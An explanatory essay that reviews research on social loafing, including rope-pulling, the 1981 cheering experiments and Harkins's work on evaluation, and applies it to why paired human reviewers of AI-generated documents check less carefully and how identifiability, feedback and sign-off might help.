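# Identifiability, evaluation and named sign-off as remedies for loafing among reviewers

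## Why people who share a checking task try less, and what could stop it

When a mistake would be serious, an organisation may ask two people to approve the same AI-generated document. The first skims it, expecting a colleague to read it closely afterwards. The colleague sees that someone has already approved it and skims it too, so the document is approved twice without anyone reading it carefully.

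Psychologists call the general form of this problem social loafing, which means that people put in less effort when they pool their work with others' than when they work alone. It matters for any reviewer, meaning anyone whose job is to check work by a machine or another person before others rely on it. Experiments since 1981, when researchers gave shouting volunteers a microphone each, have pointed to a remedy. *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993), a review of the research, found that people mostly stop loafing once someone can identify and evaluate what each of them has done. Workplaces have tools that resemble this remedy, such as signatures, automatic logs and individual accuracy scores. Some of these may make people check better, but others may only show afterwards who checked.

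People who study checking at work have described this problem under other names. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, lists among the reasons checks fail that staff believe someone else will catch any mistake. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, found the same belief when they reviewed two-person checks for the operator of a UK nuclear site, where checking had become habitual and involved little real appraisal. Neither source measured how many errors were missed because of this belief.

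### Lost motivation and lost coordination

Research on loafing began with Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who measured how hard people pulled a rope alone and in groups, and published the results in 1913. Groups pulled harder than individuals, but less hard than their members' individual pulls combined. Schimmel and Daniel's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* gives the example of two people who can each pull with 100 units of force but together manage about 180.

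Ringelmann put this down to coordination loss, because people pull at slightly different moments and some force is wasted even if everyone tries as hard as they can. The other possibility is motivation loss, where each person pulls less hard. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues separated the two by blindfolding volunteers and letting them believe that others were pulling on the same rope, when each volunteer was pulling alone. Without teammates there could be no coordination loss, so any drop in force had to come from motivation. The volunteers still pulled less hard than when they knew they were alone.

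Social loafing refers only to the loss of motivation, not to poor coordination. If two reviewers both spend the afternoon on the first ten pages because nobody divided up the document, they have a coordination problem. Making them sign their names will not solve it, because they need a division of labour.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the lost motivation. One is that when everyone's work is pooled, nobody can blame a person for a poor contribution or credit them for a good one. Another is that people feel their own effort is dispensable because the others will probably do enough, which tempts them to free ride. A third is that nobody can judge each person's share. Putting a person's name on their work gives them little reason to try if no one can tell whether the work is any good. Shepperd firmly supports this third explanation, arguing that concern about evaluation raises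 effort and identifiability as such does not.

Another, less obvious motive is the wish not to be a sucker, which Kerr showed in 1983 with a task that involved pumping air. Volunteers slacked off when they had a capable, hard-working partner, which is ordinary free riding, but also when a capable partner appeared to be free riding on them. Volunteers who worked for themselves next to someone lazy kept up their effort, so the others were not just copying a lazy partner. A reviewer who suspects that the second signatory never reads anything may also try less.

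Shepperd sorts remedies for loafing into three groups: rewarding people for contributing, making each contribution indispensable, and making contributing less burdensome. Signatures, logs and scores all belong to the first group, which also includes other incentives. In a 1989 experiment, Shepperd and Wright told some volunteers that their group could skip a tedious memory task if it did well enough. Those volunteers worked as hard as people working individually, although their contributions were anonymous.

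### When two reviewers are no better than one

How much loafing does it take to make the second reviewer useless? Take a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in a document when working alone, and so misses 20%. Add an equally good partner, and assume that their misses are independent, meaning that whether one of them overlooks an error has no bearing on whether the other does. An error survives only if both miss it. The pair therefore catches

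1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96, or 96%.

Now suppose that sharing the task lowers each person's catch rate to some smaller figure, q. The pair does exactly as well as one person working alone when

1 − (1 − q)² = 0.8.

This gives (1 − q)² = 0.2, so 1 − q is about 0.447 and q is about 0.553. If sharing lowers each reviewer's detection rate from 80% to about 55%, the second reviewer adds nothing, and below that the pair does worse than one reviewer working alone.

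If a person working alone catches a share p of errors, a pair matches that person when each member catches q = 1 − √(1 − p). Good reviewers have less room for loafing than poor ones. People who catch 95% alone can fall to about 78%, a drop of less than a fifth, before the pair loses its advantage, while people who catch 50% can lose about two fifths of their catch rate. Losses this large do happen. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, pairs who monitored automation did no better than people working alone.

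All of this assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, which is optimistic. ISMP distinguishes a person's own mental slips, such as miscalculating a dose, from errors that the surroundings provoke, such as misreading a confusing drug label. A second person will rarely repeat the miscalculation but may well misread the same label. AI-generated text seems likely to provoke many errors of the second kind. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), studies have found that users treat fluent style and the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Two reviewers who share that habit will tend to miss the same invented fact.

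Nuclear safety analysts have a formula for linked failures, from a method called THERP. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives it in a general form. After a first person fails, the second fails with probability a + (1 − a)k, where k is the second person's chance of failing when the two are independent and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The method's "high" dependence sets a at 0.5, so the second reviewer misses 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 60% of whatever the first missed. The pair lets through 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of errors and catches 88%, compared with 96% if the reviewers were independent. The break-even point also rises from about 55% to about 69%, so much milder loafing is enough to cancel the benefit.

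These figures are only an illustration. Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a technical basis for the method's dependence values, which analysts have used unchanged for over four decades. Their estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. But each estimate is based on 12 to 16 trials, and the same student performed both actions, which is quite different from two people reading one document.

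*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a cancer-diagnosis experiment, offers better evidence that people share blind spots. It combined individual diagnoses into synthetic committees that decided by majority vote. Participants without AI help were right 67.8% of the time on their own. Their committees would have reached 75.6% if errors had been independent, but they reached 70.5%, about a third of the expected gain. Loafing probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because the committees were synthetic. AI help during the diagnosis made the remaining errors more varied, so it does not always lead people to the same mistakes.

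One partial remedy is a blinded second check, which the second reviewer makes without seeing the first reviewer's result. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Blinding keeps the first result from influencing the second reviewer, but the temptation to loaf remains because the second reviewer still knows there is a first.

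Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) describes a study in which Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, which took an average of 6.4 minutes each, but the checks were rarely independent. Where double checks were required, the researchers found no significant link between checking and fewer or less serious errors. There must have been few unchecked doses to compare against, however, so this is weaker evidence against double checking than it may seem.

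Double checks sometimes catch more errors than the formula for two independent checkers predicts. In a 2018 simulation of sepsis care cited by ISMP, single checks caught 9% of dosing errors and double checks caught 33%, compared with a predicted 17% or so. For wrong vials, single checks caught 54% and double checks caught 100%, compared with a predicted 79%. Perhaps the nurses helped each other think. They presumably also knew that someone would review their performance, which is rarely true on an ordinary shift.

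### Four links from a name to an effort

For identifiability to make a reviewer try harder, four things have to hold:

1. The work is traceable to a person. This is identifiability.
2. Someone can judge the work by comparing it with a standard. This is evaluation potential, and the judge may be the reviewer.
3. Someone will in fact judge it.
4. The reviewer expects this while working.

Only the fourth link, the reviewer's expectation of an inspection, directly affects effort. Even a thorough inspection cannot change how reviewers read if they never hear about it. Someone who wrongly expects an inspection may read very carefully at first, but over months reviewers will probably notice that nobody ever looks. Sustaining the expectation therefore depends on the other three links being real. Accountability, the expectation of having to answer to someone for one's work, with consequences, is a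 strong form of the fourth link.

A second person can sometimes provide identifiability and evaluation informally. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) had 20 computer science students program with an AI assistant, both alone and with a human partner. With a partner, they relied significantly less on AI-generated code, and the effect was strongest when the pair shared one assistant. Students said that being watched by their partner made them use the AI more responsibly. This is the opposite of loafing, probably because each student could see what the other was doing as it happened. However, the study measured how much students relied on the AI's code, not whether they caught its errors.

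The usual workplace tools supply different parts of the chain.

| | Traceable | Someone can judge it | Someone will judge it | Reviewer expects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Yes | Barely | Only if someone reads the log | Only if reviewers know that |
| Named sign-off | Yes | No | Usually only after harm | Sometimes, as fear of blame |
| Accuracy feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if announced beforehand |

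An audit log is an automatic record of who did what, and when. It can show that a reviewer opened a file at 10:02 and approved it at 10:04, which is suspicious if the file is forty pages long. It is much less useful for judging the quality of a two-hour session. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described asking an agent to implement something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the generated code. A log of such a session could show a lot of activity, but the study warns that the amount of interaction is not in itself evidence of effective oversight.

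Named sign-off, also called attestation, is a signed statement by a named person that they have checked the work. It leaves no doubt about who signed off, but it doesn't show how careful the check was, and in most settings nobody looks into that until something has gone wrong. Because people sign after they finish reading, a signature can improve the reading only if reviewers have it in mind from the start. ISMP warns that some staff see a double check as nothing more than a second signature or biometric scan that they need before the work can proceed. Two signatures on one document also partly bring back the problem of shared responsibility, because each signatory can point to the other.

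Accuracy feedback means telling a reviewer how many errors they caught, missed and wrongly reported. It is the only one of the three that includes a standard for judging the reviewer's work, but it takes more effort because someone has to know the right answers. The common solution is to plant test items with known answers among the real work. The scores are then useful only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones.

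Even a complete chain has limits, because however hard reviewers try, they can only find errors in what they are given to check. Lean Blog describes a checker who correctly verified everything assigned to her, but the error was insulin in a syringe that nobody had asked her to check.

### Omission and commission errors

Reviewers who work with an automated aid can make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not report it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that experienced developers who oversee coding agents sometimes assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. If the tests never run the faulty part of the code, they don't detect the fault, and a developer who relies on them approves it.

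A reviewer makes a commission error by following the aid's wrong advice when better information was available. For example, an AI tool might flag the notice period in a contract summary as a mistake and propose 60 days. The reviewer accepts the change without checking the contract, which is open in the next window and gives 30 days.

The audit log records the wrong notice period as an edit, with a name and a time, and anyone who later opens the contract can see the error. But an omission leaves only an approval, identical to the approval of a document with nothing wrong in it. Unless the missed problem causes trouble later, only a planted test item or a second reviewer who actually reads the document will reveal the omission.

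## The cheering experiments of 1981: making each person's output identifiable

Effort is easier to measure in shouting than in reviewing, because shouting louder takes more effort and a sound meter can measure the result, while an approval shows almost nothing about how hard the reviewer looked. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) used shouting and clapping to try to repeat Ringelmann's result without cumbersome rope-pulling. Eight groups of six male students sat in a soundproofed laboratory and made as much noise as they could for five seconds at a time, alone or in groups of two, four or six.

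The average sound pressure per person fell from about 3.7 dynes per square centimetre alone to 2.6 in pairs and 1.5 in groups of six. Pairs produced 71% of the noise that their members could make separately, and groups of six produced 40%. Some of that loss occurred because sound waves partly cancel each other out, people face in different directions, and their voices peak at slightly different moments, not because people made less effort.

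### Shouting with imaginary companions

To isolate effort, the researchers ran a second experiment with "pseudo-groups", in which a person believes that others are shouting too but is shouting alone. Six men at a time put on blindfolds and headphones. They were told the study was about how sensory feedback affects the sounds people make. Before each shout they heard who was to perform. During it, the headphones played a loud recording of six people shouting, so that nobody could hear himself or anyone else. On some trials the researchers switched one man's headset to a different track, where he heard that one other man, or all five, would shout with him. The others heard that he would shout alone and kept quiet, so the meter picked up only his voice.

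Ingham and colleagues had used the same trick with their blindfolded rope-pullers, but their results had another possible explanation. Volunteers could expect anyone who wasn't pulling to be watching, so a person who pulled alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder to impress it. In the shouting experiment, only the experimenters could see the performers, whatever the size of the supposed group.

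Volunteers who believed that one other person was shouting with them shouted 82% as intensely as they did alone. When they believed that five others were shouting, they shouted 74% as intensely. Real groups in the same experiment lost much more, with pairs at 66% of their potential and groups of six at 36%. Latané and colleagues concluded that loafing and poor coordination each caused about half of the loss. That fits the pairs well, since loafing explains 18 of the 34 percentage points they lost, but it explains only 26 of the 64 points lost in groups of six.

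Effort fell by 18 percentage points with one imaginary companion, and by only another 8 with four more. If checking works in a similar way, most of the loss of effort comes when an organisation goes from one reviewer to two.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors alone, and sharing the task lowers that rate by the same proportion as having one companion lowered the volunteers' output. Each member of a pair would then catch about 66%. If they miss errors independently, the pair would catch about 88%, instead of the 96% they would catch without the loss. The second reviewer would still help, but only half as much. This gives only a rough idea of the scale, because there is no particular reason to expect careful reading to decline at the same rate as shouting.

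Latané and colleagues considered several explanations. Volunteers might have already believed that other people slack off in groups, and held back to keep things fair. They might have aimed to make enough noise rather than as much as possible, although the researchers thought this unlikely because they repeatedly told volunteers to shout as loudly as possible. Or volunteers might have held back because they could "hide in the crowd", since nobody could tell how much noise each of them was making.

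The researchers put this last idea in terms of incentives. If a group of n people divides the credit for its work equally, each person gets only 1/n of the credit their own effort earns. But effort fell far less than the incentive did. If effort had fallen in proportion, volunteers in groups of six would have shouted at 17% of their solo level, not 74%. Presumably most of them kept shouting because an experimenter had asked them to.

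The argument led to the prediction that people would have reason to work equally hard in groups of any size if the researchers could identify each person's contribution and rewards depended on it.

### A microphone for each person

The 1979 experiments could not test this prediction, because shouting alone differed from shouting in a group in two ways. A volunteer who shouted alone had no companions, and he knew that the meter reading was his. Williams, Harkins and Latané separated these differences in two experiments published in 1981.

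Shepperd describes how the researchers made people identifiable in groups. Volunteers again shouted in pseudo-groups, believing they were shouting alone, with one other person or with five others. According to the course publisher Lumen Learning, the groups cheered into a single microphone in the middle of the room. As in 1979, volunteers shouted less loudly when they thought others were shouting with them.

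The researchers then gave each volunteer a microphone and explained that they could now tell how loudly each person shouted on every trial, including the group ones. This time the volunteers shouted equally loudly whether they believed they were alone or with others.

The comparison is persuasive because little else changed. The same people were in the same room with the same imaginary companions, who could still have done the work for them. If company alone made people slack off, the microphones should not have reduced the slacking.

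One weakness is that everyone shouted anonymously first and identifiably afterwards, by which time they had practised, were perhaps hoarse, and could probably guess what the microphones were for. Tired volunteers might have shouted less loudly when alone, which would also have narrowed the gap between solo and group shouting. Shepperd interprets the result as people trying harder once they were identifiable, but gives no sound levels to show whether group shouting rose or solo shouting fell.

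The other 1981 experiment instead took identifiability away from people working alone. Simms and Nichols (2014), in *Social Loafing*, report that when the researchers told volunteers that nobody could measure their individual output, the volunteers put in less effort even when shouting alone. Simms and Nichols call this loafing too, although strictly speaking social loafing requires a group.

Together, the two experiments suggest that what matters is whether someone can trace the work, not whether anyone shares it:

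| | Nobody can trace the sound to the person | The experimenter can trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Shouting alone | Less effort | Full effort |
| Believing that others are shouting too | Less effort | Full effort |

The top left cell matters most for organisations that want to stop reviewers loafing. It suggests that giving each document to a single reviewer, who cannot rely on a colleague, may not be enough. Someone who checks documents alone, but whose checking nobody can assess, is in much the same position as a volunteer shouting alone without a working meter.

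### Hiding in the crowd or saving strength

Latané and colleagues suggested another possible explanation for the 1979 results. Each volunteer shouted both alone and in groups, and some may have saved their strength for the solo trials, when they could earn the credit. If so, loafing would be a by-product of the experiment's design, and people who worked in only one size of group might not loaf at all.

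Norbert Kerr and Steven Bruun tested this idea, which they called the "me first" explanation, in 1981, using air pumping rather than shouting. The explanation implies that the effect should appear only when the same person performs in groups of several sizes. Their first experiment contradicted it. A second experiment supported the "hide in the crowd" explanation, that people try less in larger groups because they are more anonymous.

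This matters for reviewers because many of them do only shared checks. If people loafed only to save energy for solo work, a nurse or auditor with no solo checks would have no reason to loaf. Kerr and Bruun's results suggest that such a person would still be tempted. These results also make the 1981 cheering findings more convincing, because a different team found that anonymity mattered in a different task.

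### From cheering to checking

Volunteers knew that the microphones recorded how loudly each of them shouted and that the experimenters could compare them with everyone else. The cheering experiments therefore cannot show whether people tried harder because they were being measured or because they were being judged. Harkins later ran experiments that separated the two.

Shouting is also an unusually simple task. Latané and colleagues used the psychologist Ivan Steiner's distinction between tasks in which people try to do as much as possible and tasks in which they try to get something right. Shouting is the first kind, while checking is a mixture, because a reviewer should find as many errors as possible without reporting errors that aren't there. Just as a volunteer with a microphone could shout louder, a reviewer under pressure to look diligent could flag more passages without judging any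 of them better.

Reviewing also differs from cheering in how individual contributions add up. Every extra shout makes a group louder, but catching an error that another reviewer has already caught adds nothing.

A 1977 experiment by Petty, Harkins, Williams and Latané used a task more like reviewing, in which people evaluated poems and editorials. Those who believed they were among several unidentifiable evaluators reported less mental effort than those who had sole responsibility. This suggests that loafing extends to reading and judging, but self-reported effort is weaker evidence than a sound-meter reading, and it doesn't show whether the judgements got worse.

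Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues (1985), in *Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure*, tested loafing on several tasks, first by repeating the pseudo-group method. Students sat in pairs on either side of a divider, wearing blindfolds, earplugs and headphones. When they believed their partner was shouting too, they shouted about 85% as intensely as they did alone, close to the 82% found in 1979. They clapped as intensely when they believed their partner was clapping too as they did alone. Latané and colleagues had measured a drop in clapping in real groups, so poor coordination may have caused some or all of it.

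In another task, which did have a right answer, the students counted rapid tones through headphones. When they counted either individually or with a partner, but not both at once, they were more accurate with a partner, miscounting by an average of 0.32 tones per series instead of 0.43. They loafed only when they had to count some tones individually and others jointly at the same time. They then seemed to favour the individual tones, much as the "me first" explanation would predict. This complicates Kerr and Bruun's conclusion, at least for tasks that divide people's attention. However, the task isn't a clean test of anonymity, because each student answered by holding up fingers, so their individual counts may have been visible even when they worked with a partner.

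Barefoot and colleagues also found that financial incentives tied to performance did not affect loafing. This finding fits poorly with the incentive argument of 1979, which implies that people should loaf less when their own effort pays off.

Difficulty may matter too. Simms and Nichols describe a 1985 study in which Jackson and Williams concluded that people do better individually on simple tasks but collectively on difficult ones. Jackson and Williams suggested that working in a group may relieve some of the stress. If so, making reviewers identifiable might help with a routine check of dates and totals but be less useful, or even harmful, when the errors are subtle. In *Social loafing and social facilitation* (1989), sixty-four students solved computer mazes, either alone or near someone playing on a separate computer, and some knew that their scores were identifiable. How well they did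 depended partly on the complexity of the maze and on whether someone else was there.

None of these studies repeats the 1981 microphone experiment. Schimmel and Daniel cite its result in their history of loafing research and describe later work on culture, group cohesion and virtual teams, but mention no direct replication. Some workplace evidence supports the general link between visibility and effort. According to Simms and Nichols, Liden and colleagues studied existing groups in two companies in 2004 and found less loafing among people who thought their work was visible. This was a correlation, though, and hard workers may be more likely to feel noticed. Tan and Tan followed management students through a semester of group assignments, and their results did not support a similar prediction about visibility and other features of the work.

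People can also stop loafing without becoming identifiable. Shepperd describes a 1981 study in which students at a secretarial school typed more slowly when the researchers pooled their speeds with those of randomly chosen classmates. Those grouped with friends tended to type faster than students working individually. A reviewer who doesn't want to let down a colleague might therefore read carefully even without an individual score.

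The cheering experiments also cannot show how long the benefit of identifiability lasts. Volunteers shouted for a few seconds at a time on a single day, while a reviewer may check similar documents for years. Simms and Nichols describe a 1998 study by Hoeksema-van Orden in which people worked for 25 minutes, for three and a half hours or for 20 hours without sleep. Tired people were more inclined to loaf, and one suggested remedy was to give public feedback on each person's contribution. Reviewers near the end of a long shift may need similar feedback, because having their name on a form may no longer motivate them much to keep reading.

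## Harkins's later experiments: identifiable output must also be open to evaluation

Stephen Harkins, a psychologist at Northeastern University who had helped to run the cheering experiments of 1981, spent much of the next two decades studying whether people had tried harder because someone was measuring them or judging them. Shouting was of little use for separating the two explanations, because anyone who can read a sound meter can also compare the readings. Harkins and several colleagues therefore turned to other tasks, mainly listing uses for an everyday object and watching for signals.

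### A name without a standard

In 1985 Harkins and Jeffrey Jackson asked people to list as many uses as they could for an object. As Shepperd describes the procedure, the researchers told some participants that their individual lists would be identifiable and others that all the lists would be pooled. The object was always a knife, but the researchers also told half of the participants that everyone had the same object and the other half that each person had a different one.

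The story about different objects was meant to rule out comparison. Some objects have more uses than others, so if only one participant has a doorknob, the experimenter can know that this participant listed 25 uses for it but has no standard for judging whether 25 is good.

| | Everyone has the same object | Each person has a different object |
|---|---|---|
| Lists are identifiable | More effort | Less effort |
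| Lists are pooled | Less effort | Less effort |

People tried harder only when their lists were both identifiable and comparable. People whose lists were identifiable but not comparable tried no harder than those whose lists were anonymous. This result is the main experimental support for Shepperd's emphasis on evaluation.

Many reviewers' working conditions match the top right cell. A firm may know that one of its reviewers approved 60 AI-drafted letters last week and sent back four. Unless someone knows how many of the 64 contained mistakes, those figures don't show how careful the reviewer was, just as a count of 25 uses for a doorknob doesn't show how hard a participant tried.

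A name may have more effect at work than it did in this experiment. The participants had little to lose, whereas an employer might dismiss a reviewer for approving a file unopened, which a log is enough to prove. Names may therefore discourage outright neglect. Harkins and Jackson's result casts doubt on whether names also turn passable effort into full effort, since nobody can tell the two apart without a standard.

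### Company and evaluation

Loafing research seemed to contradict older research on social facilitation, in which the presence of other people improves performance. The older research goes back to 1898, when Triplett showed that children turned a fishing reel faster against a live competitor than alone. Volunteers in the cheering experiments, however, tried less hard when they were with others.

Harkins argued in 1987 that researchers had been changing two things at once. Someone who moves from working alone to working beside another person may also start or stop being evaluated, depending on whether anyone can still tell the two people's work apart. Harkins therefore varied the two factors independently. Participants worked either alone or beside someone else, and in each case the experimenter either could or could not evaluate their work.

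Rauzi (1988) summarises the two experiments in *The moderating effects of evaluation apprehension and group goals on social loafing*. With the number of workers held constant, people did better when someone could evaluate their output. People in pairs also did better than people working alone. Working alongside someone therefore improved performance, and the drop in performance in the loafing experiments came from pooling the work so that nobody could evaluate each person's share.

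The cheering experiments had already suggested that relying on a single reviewer may not be enough to stop loafing. Given these results, it could even make things worse, because the remaining reviewer also loses the company of a second reviewer. The comparison isn't exact, because Harkins's pairs worked side by side, while two people who approve the same document often work days apart and never meet.

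### What a standard is worth

The standard a judge needs can be other people's performance, an objective maximum such as the number of problems in a test, or the person's own previous results (Seitchik and Harkins, 2014, *The Effects of Nonconscious and Conscious Goals on Performance*).

Seitchik and Harkins also report the means from an experiment by Harkins, White and Utman (2000), in which students had ten minutes to list uses for a knife. Half of the students believed that the experimenter could evaluate their lists. The researchers asked some students to do their best and told others that earlier participants had managed 40 uses, presenting that number either as a point of interest or as a target.

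| Mean number of uses | Asked to do their best | Told that others managed 40 | Urged to strive for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter can evaluate | 31.3 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Experimenter cannot evaluate | 19.3 | 30.2 | 32.1 |

Among students who had no standard, those who expected no evaluation produced 38% fewer uses than those who expected it. Mentioning the figure of 40 in passing closed about nine tenths of that gap, even though the experimenter still couldn't evaluate the students. They already knew roughly how many uses they had written, so that figure was all they needed to judge themselves.

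Evaluation by the experimenter still raised performance further. Among students who had the target, those the experimenter evaluated almost reached it, while the others stopped at about 32. Seitchik and Harkins explain that this level was enough to satisfy the students' own wish to know that they had done reasonably well.

When Seitchik and Harkins repeated the experiment with twelve minutes instead of ten, evaluated students produced 27.5 uses and unevaluated ones 15.5. Unevaluated students who had heard about the 40 produced 27.7. With 171 students spread over twelve conditions, each mean comes from only about 14 people, but the means closely match the earlier results.

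A small change in procedure produced this large difference. Each student took part in a separate session, alone in a cubicle. In the evaluated condition, the experimenter came in at the end, counted the uses and put the sheet into an envelope with other people's. In the other condition, the student put the sheet into the envelope before opening the door. Since no student had a teammate to rely on, the drop in output was due entirely to the lack of evaluation.

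A standard can also lead people to stop once they meet it. In a second experiment, Seitchik and Harkins urged some students to strive for only 28 uses, about what evaluated students had managed when doing their best. Among these students, evaluation made no reliable difference. If a manager asks reviewers for at least two comments on every document, careful reviewers may stop at two.

### Who has to do the judging

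Harkins and Jackson had shown that people work harder when their output can be compared with others', but not whether they cared about the experimenter's comparison or their own. When everyone lists uses for the same object, such as a knife, the experimenter can rank the lists, but participants might also compare themselves with the others. In 1987 Kate Szymanski and Harkins tried to separate the effect of the experimenter's judgement from that of the participants' own.

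In another of Harkins's experiments, participants again listed uses for an object. Some believed the experimenter could evaluate their lists, and others believed their lists were anonymous. Half of all participants also expected to hear the average number of uses listed by the previous term's participants, which would give them a social standard for judging themselves. Shepperd reports that expecting evaluation by the experimenter raised output, as predicted. Expecting to hear the average also raised output, even when lists were anonymous and only the participants themselves would know how well they had done.

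The following year Harkins and Szymanski used a vigilance task, in which people watch for signals and report them. It is probably the task in this research most like checking. Its objective standard is the number of signals that actually appeared, but people can use it only if they keep track of the signals as they go. Harkins (2000), in *The Potency of the Potential for Experimenter and Self-Evaluation*, reports that the prospect of judging themselves motivated participants enough to do this, and that they performed as well as participants whom the experimenter could evaluate.

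Harkins then doubled the number of signals, which made keeping track of them more effortful. Participants who could only evaluate themselves now did worse than those who faced evaluation by the experimenter. Harkins concluded that, at least on simple tasks, people work less hard for self-evaluation than for an experimenter's evaluation. The students who stopped at 32 uses when urged to reach 40 had shown the same reluctance to work hard for self-evaluation.

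A reviewer of a two-page letter could easily compare the mistakes they found with a list of the mistakes it contained. With a 200-page report the comparison takes a lot of work, and Harkins's result suggests that many people won't bother. If an organisation wants reviewers to judge their own work, it should probably count the mistakes they found and missed for them.

Szymanski, Garczynski and Harkins (2000), in *The Contribution of the Potential for Evaluation to Coaction Effects*, found that people performed better when someone working alongside them could evaluate their performance than when nobody could. People did no better when both they and a coworker could evaluate their performance than when only one of them could. Earlier experiments by Szymanski and Harkins had found the same when the possible evaluators were the experimenter and the participant.

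People did better when both the experimenter and a colleague could evaluate them than when only one of the two could. Perhaps anyone who works hard enough to satisfy one outsider has already satisfied themselves, while a second outsider brings a new opinion to worry about. The office equivalent would be to show a reviewer's accuracy score to both a manager and a fellow reviewer. Showing it privately to the reviewer as well would add no motivation, though it might still help the reviewer learn.

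Visibility to colleagues may help most when people are tired. *Social loafing under fatigue* (Hoeksema-van Orden, 1998) tested this in its second experiment. Everyone worked in groups for 20 hours without sleep, and the researchers promised public feedback on either the group's result or each member's. Performance declined less when they promised individual feedback. Because both kinds of feedback were public, the difference must come from singling out individuals, and the study can't show whether private scores would have worked as well.

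### Judging the group instead of its members

All of these judges need to know what each person did. In 1989 Harkins and Szymanski tested whether the prospect of evaluating the group as a whole would also motivate people to work. They pointed out that participants in earlier loafing experiments could not evaluate their joint product because nobody had given them a standard for it. When Harkins and Szymanski supplied one, loafing disappeared in both of their experiments. One used a task in which people try to do as much as possible, and the other used a task in which they try to get something right.

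This result is encouraging for reviewers because it is often easier to score a team than its members. If a department plants 50 mistakes in a month's documents and 12 get through, it knows the team's catch rate without recording who read what. The experiments also weaken the case for naming reviewers, since groups of strangers with no individual scores stopped loafing when they could tell how well the group had done.

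Rauzi's own experiment tested group targets. Students in groups of four wrote uses for an object on slips of paper and dropped the slips down tubes into a box. To make some groups feel evaluated, Rauzi showed them that the box had a separate compartment for each person and told them they all had the same object. Other groups saw a box without partitions and were told their objects differed. Half the groups also received a target of two and a half times their score in a shorter first round.

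In Rauzi's thesis, groups with individual evaluation, a group target or both produced more than groups with neither. This fits the 1989 results but adds only modest support, because Rauzi doubted whether the students had felt evaluated, or had loafed at all.

### The collective effort model

By the early 1990s, researchers had found many ways to reduce loafing, and evaluation began to look like just one of them. In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined the results of 78 studies and found that people working collectively performed, on average, 0.44 standard deviations below people working individually. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical group member would outperform about 33 of every 100 people working individually, instead of the 50 expected without loafing.

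The strongest influences on loafing were whether anyone could evaluate individual contributions, how meaningful the task was, how well people expected their co-workers to perform, and culture. Loafing was weaker in studies from East Asia than in Western ones, and weaker among women than men.

Shepperd describes an experiment in which students working in pairs contributed more when the task meant more to them. Brickner, Harkins and Ostrom (1986) asked students for their thoughts on a plan for final-year comprehensive exams. Some heard that the exams would be introduced at their own university while they were there. Others heard that the exams would be introduced at another university, or only after they had graduated. Among students who worked in pairs, those who might have to sit the exams came up with more thoughts.

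The evidence on how expectations of co-workers affect effort is harder to apply. Karau and Williams found that people tend to loaf when they expect their co-workers to do well, presumably because their own effort seems unnecessary. But in a 1985 experiment that Rauzi describes, Jackson and Harkins told volunteers that an equally able partner intended either to shout as hard as possible or hardly to try, and the volunteers matched the effort they expected from their partner. A reviewer who expects little effort from a colleague might work harder to compensate or make little effort too, and these experiments don't show which is more likely in a workplace.

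To make sense of so many influences, Karau and Williams proposed the collective effort model. It builds on an older theory of motivation, which Shepperd and Taylor, in *Social Loafing and Expectancy-Value Theory*, express as a product:

effort = expectancy × instrumentality × value.

Expectancy is the belief that trying harder leads to better performance. Instrumentality is the belief that better performance leads to some outcome, and value is how much the person wants that outcome, after subtracting the downsides. Because the model multiplies the three, a person has no reason to try if any of them is zero.

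For someone working in a group, instrumentality has three parts. The person's performance must affect the group's performance, which must affect what the group gets, which must affect what the person gets. Reviewers can easily doubt any of these links. They may think that a colleague will catch the mistakes anyway, that managers will publish the document whatever the reviewers find, or that a better document won't benefit them.

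The model shows why checking in pairs may tempt people to loaf. A reviewer who works alone and catches 80% of errors raises the share caught from zero to 80%. As the second of two equally good, independent reviewers, the same person raises it from 80% to 96%, which is only a fifth of the gain for the same effort.

People do seem to notice whether their own effort will affect the result. Shepperd and Taylor describe a 1983 experiment in which Kerr and Bruun told people that they were either better or worse than their partner at blowing air. The stronger partners worked harder when the pair's score was that of its better member, and the weaker partners worked harder when it was that of its weaker member. Finding an error is closer to the first arrangement, since only one person needs to spot it. A junior who checks documents alongside a senior expert may reasonably conclude that their own reading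 hardly matters.

In this model, evaluation is only one way to make effort worthwhile. It gives a person something to gain or lose, such as approval or embarrassment, however the group does. But this works only if the person cares about the approval and expects effort to earn it. A reviewer might not care about a score that nobody discusses, or might stop trying if the score seems to depend on luck.

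In 1999 Shepperd and Taylor tested the model directly. They asked 103 students, in groups of up to five, to list uses for a knife while sitting in separate cubicles. Some students believed the experimenter would count their individual contributions, and others believed their slips would go into a common box uncounted. The researchers promised some groups free pizza or cinema tickets if they finished in the top 10% of 40 groups.

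The students then had four practice rounds with invented results. Some heard that their group ranked between the 82nd and 92nd percentiles, so a prize was within reach if they worked hard. Others heard that their group had slipped from the 86th percentile to the 49th, so their own effort was unlikely to matter. People worked hard, even on a collective task, when they believed their own performance would affect how the group did. In a second experiment, people also worked hard when they believed the group's performance would decide what it received.

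This challenges the idea that a standard is enough to prevent loafing. Students in the slipping groups had a standard for their group's result, as Harkins and Szymanski's participants did in 1989, but their effort still depended on whether they thought it could make a difference. However, four rounds of worsening news could also have discouraged them for other reasons.

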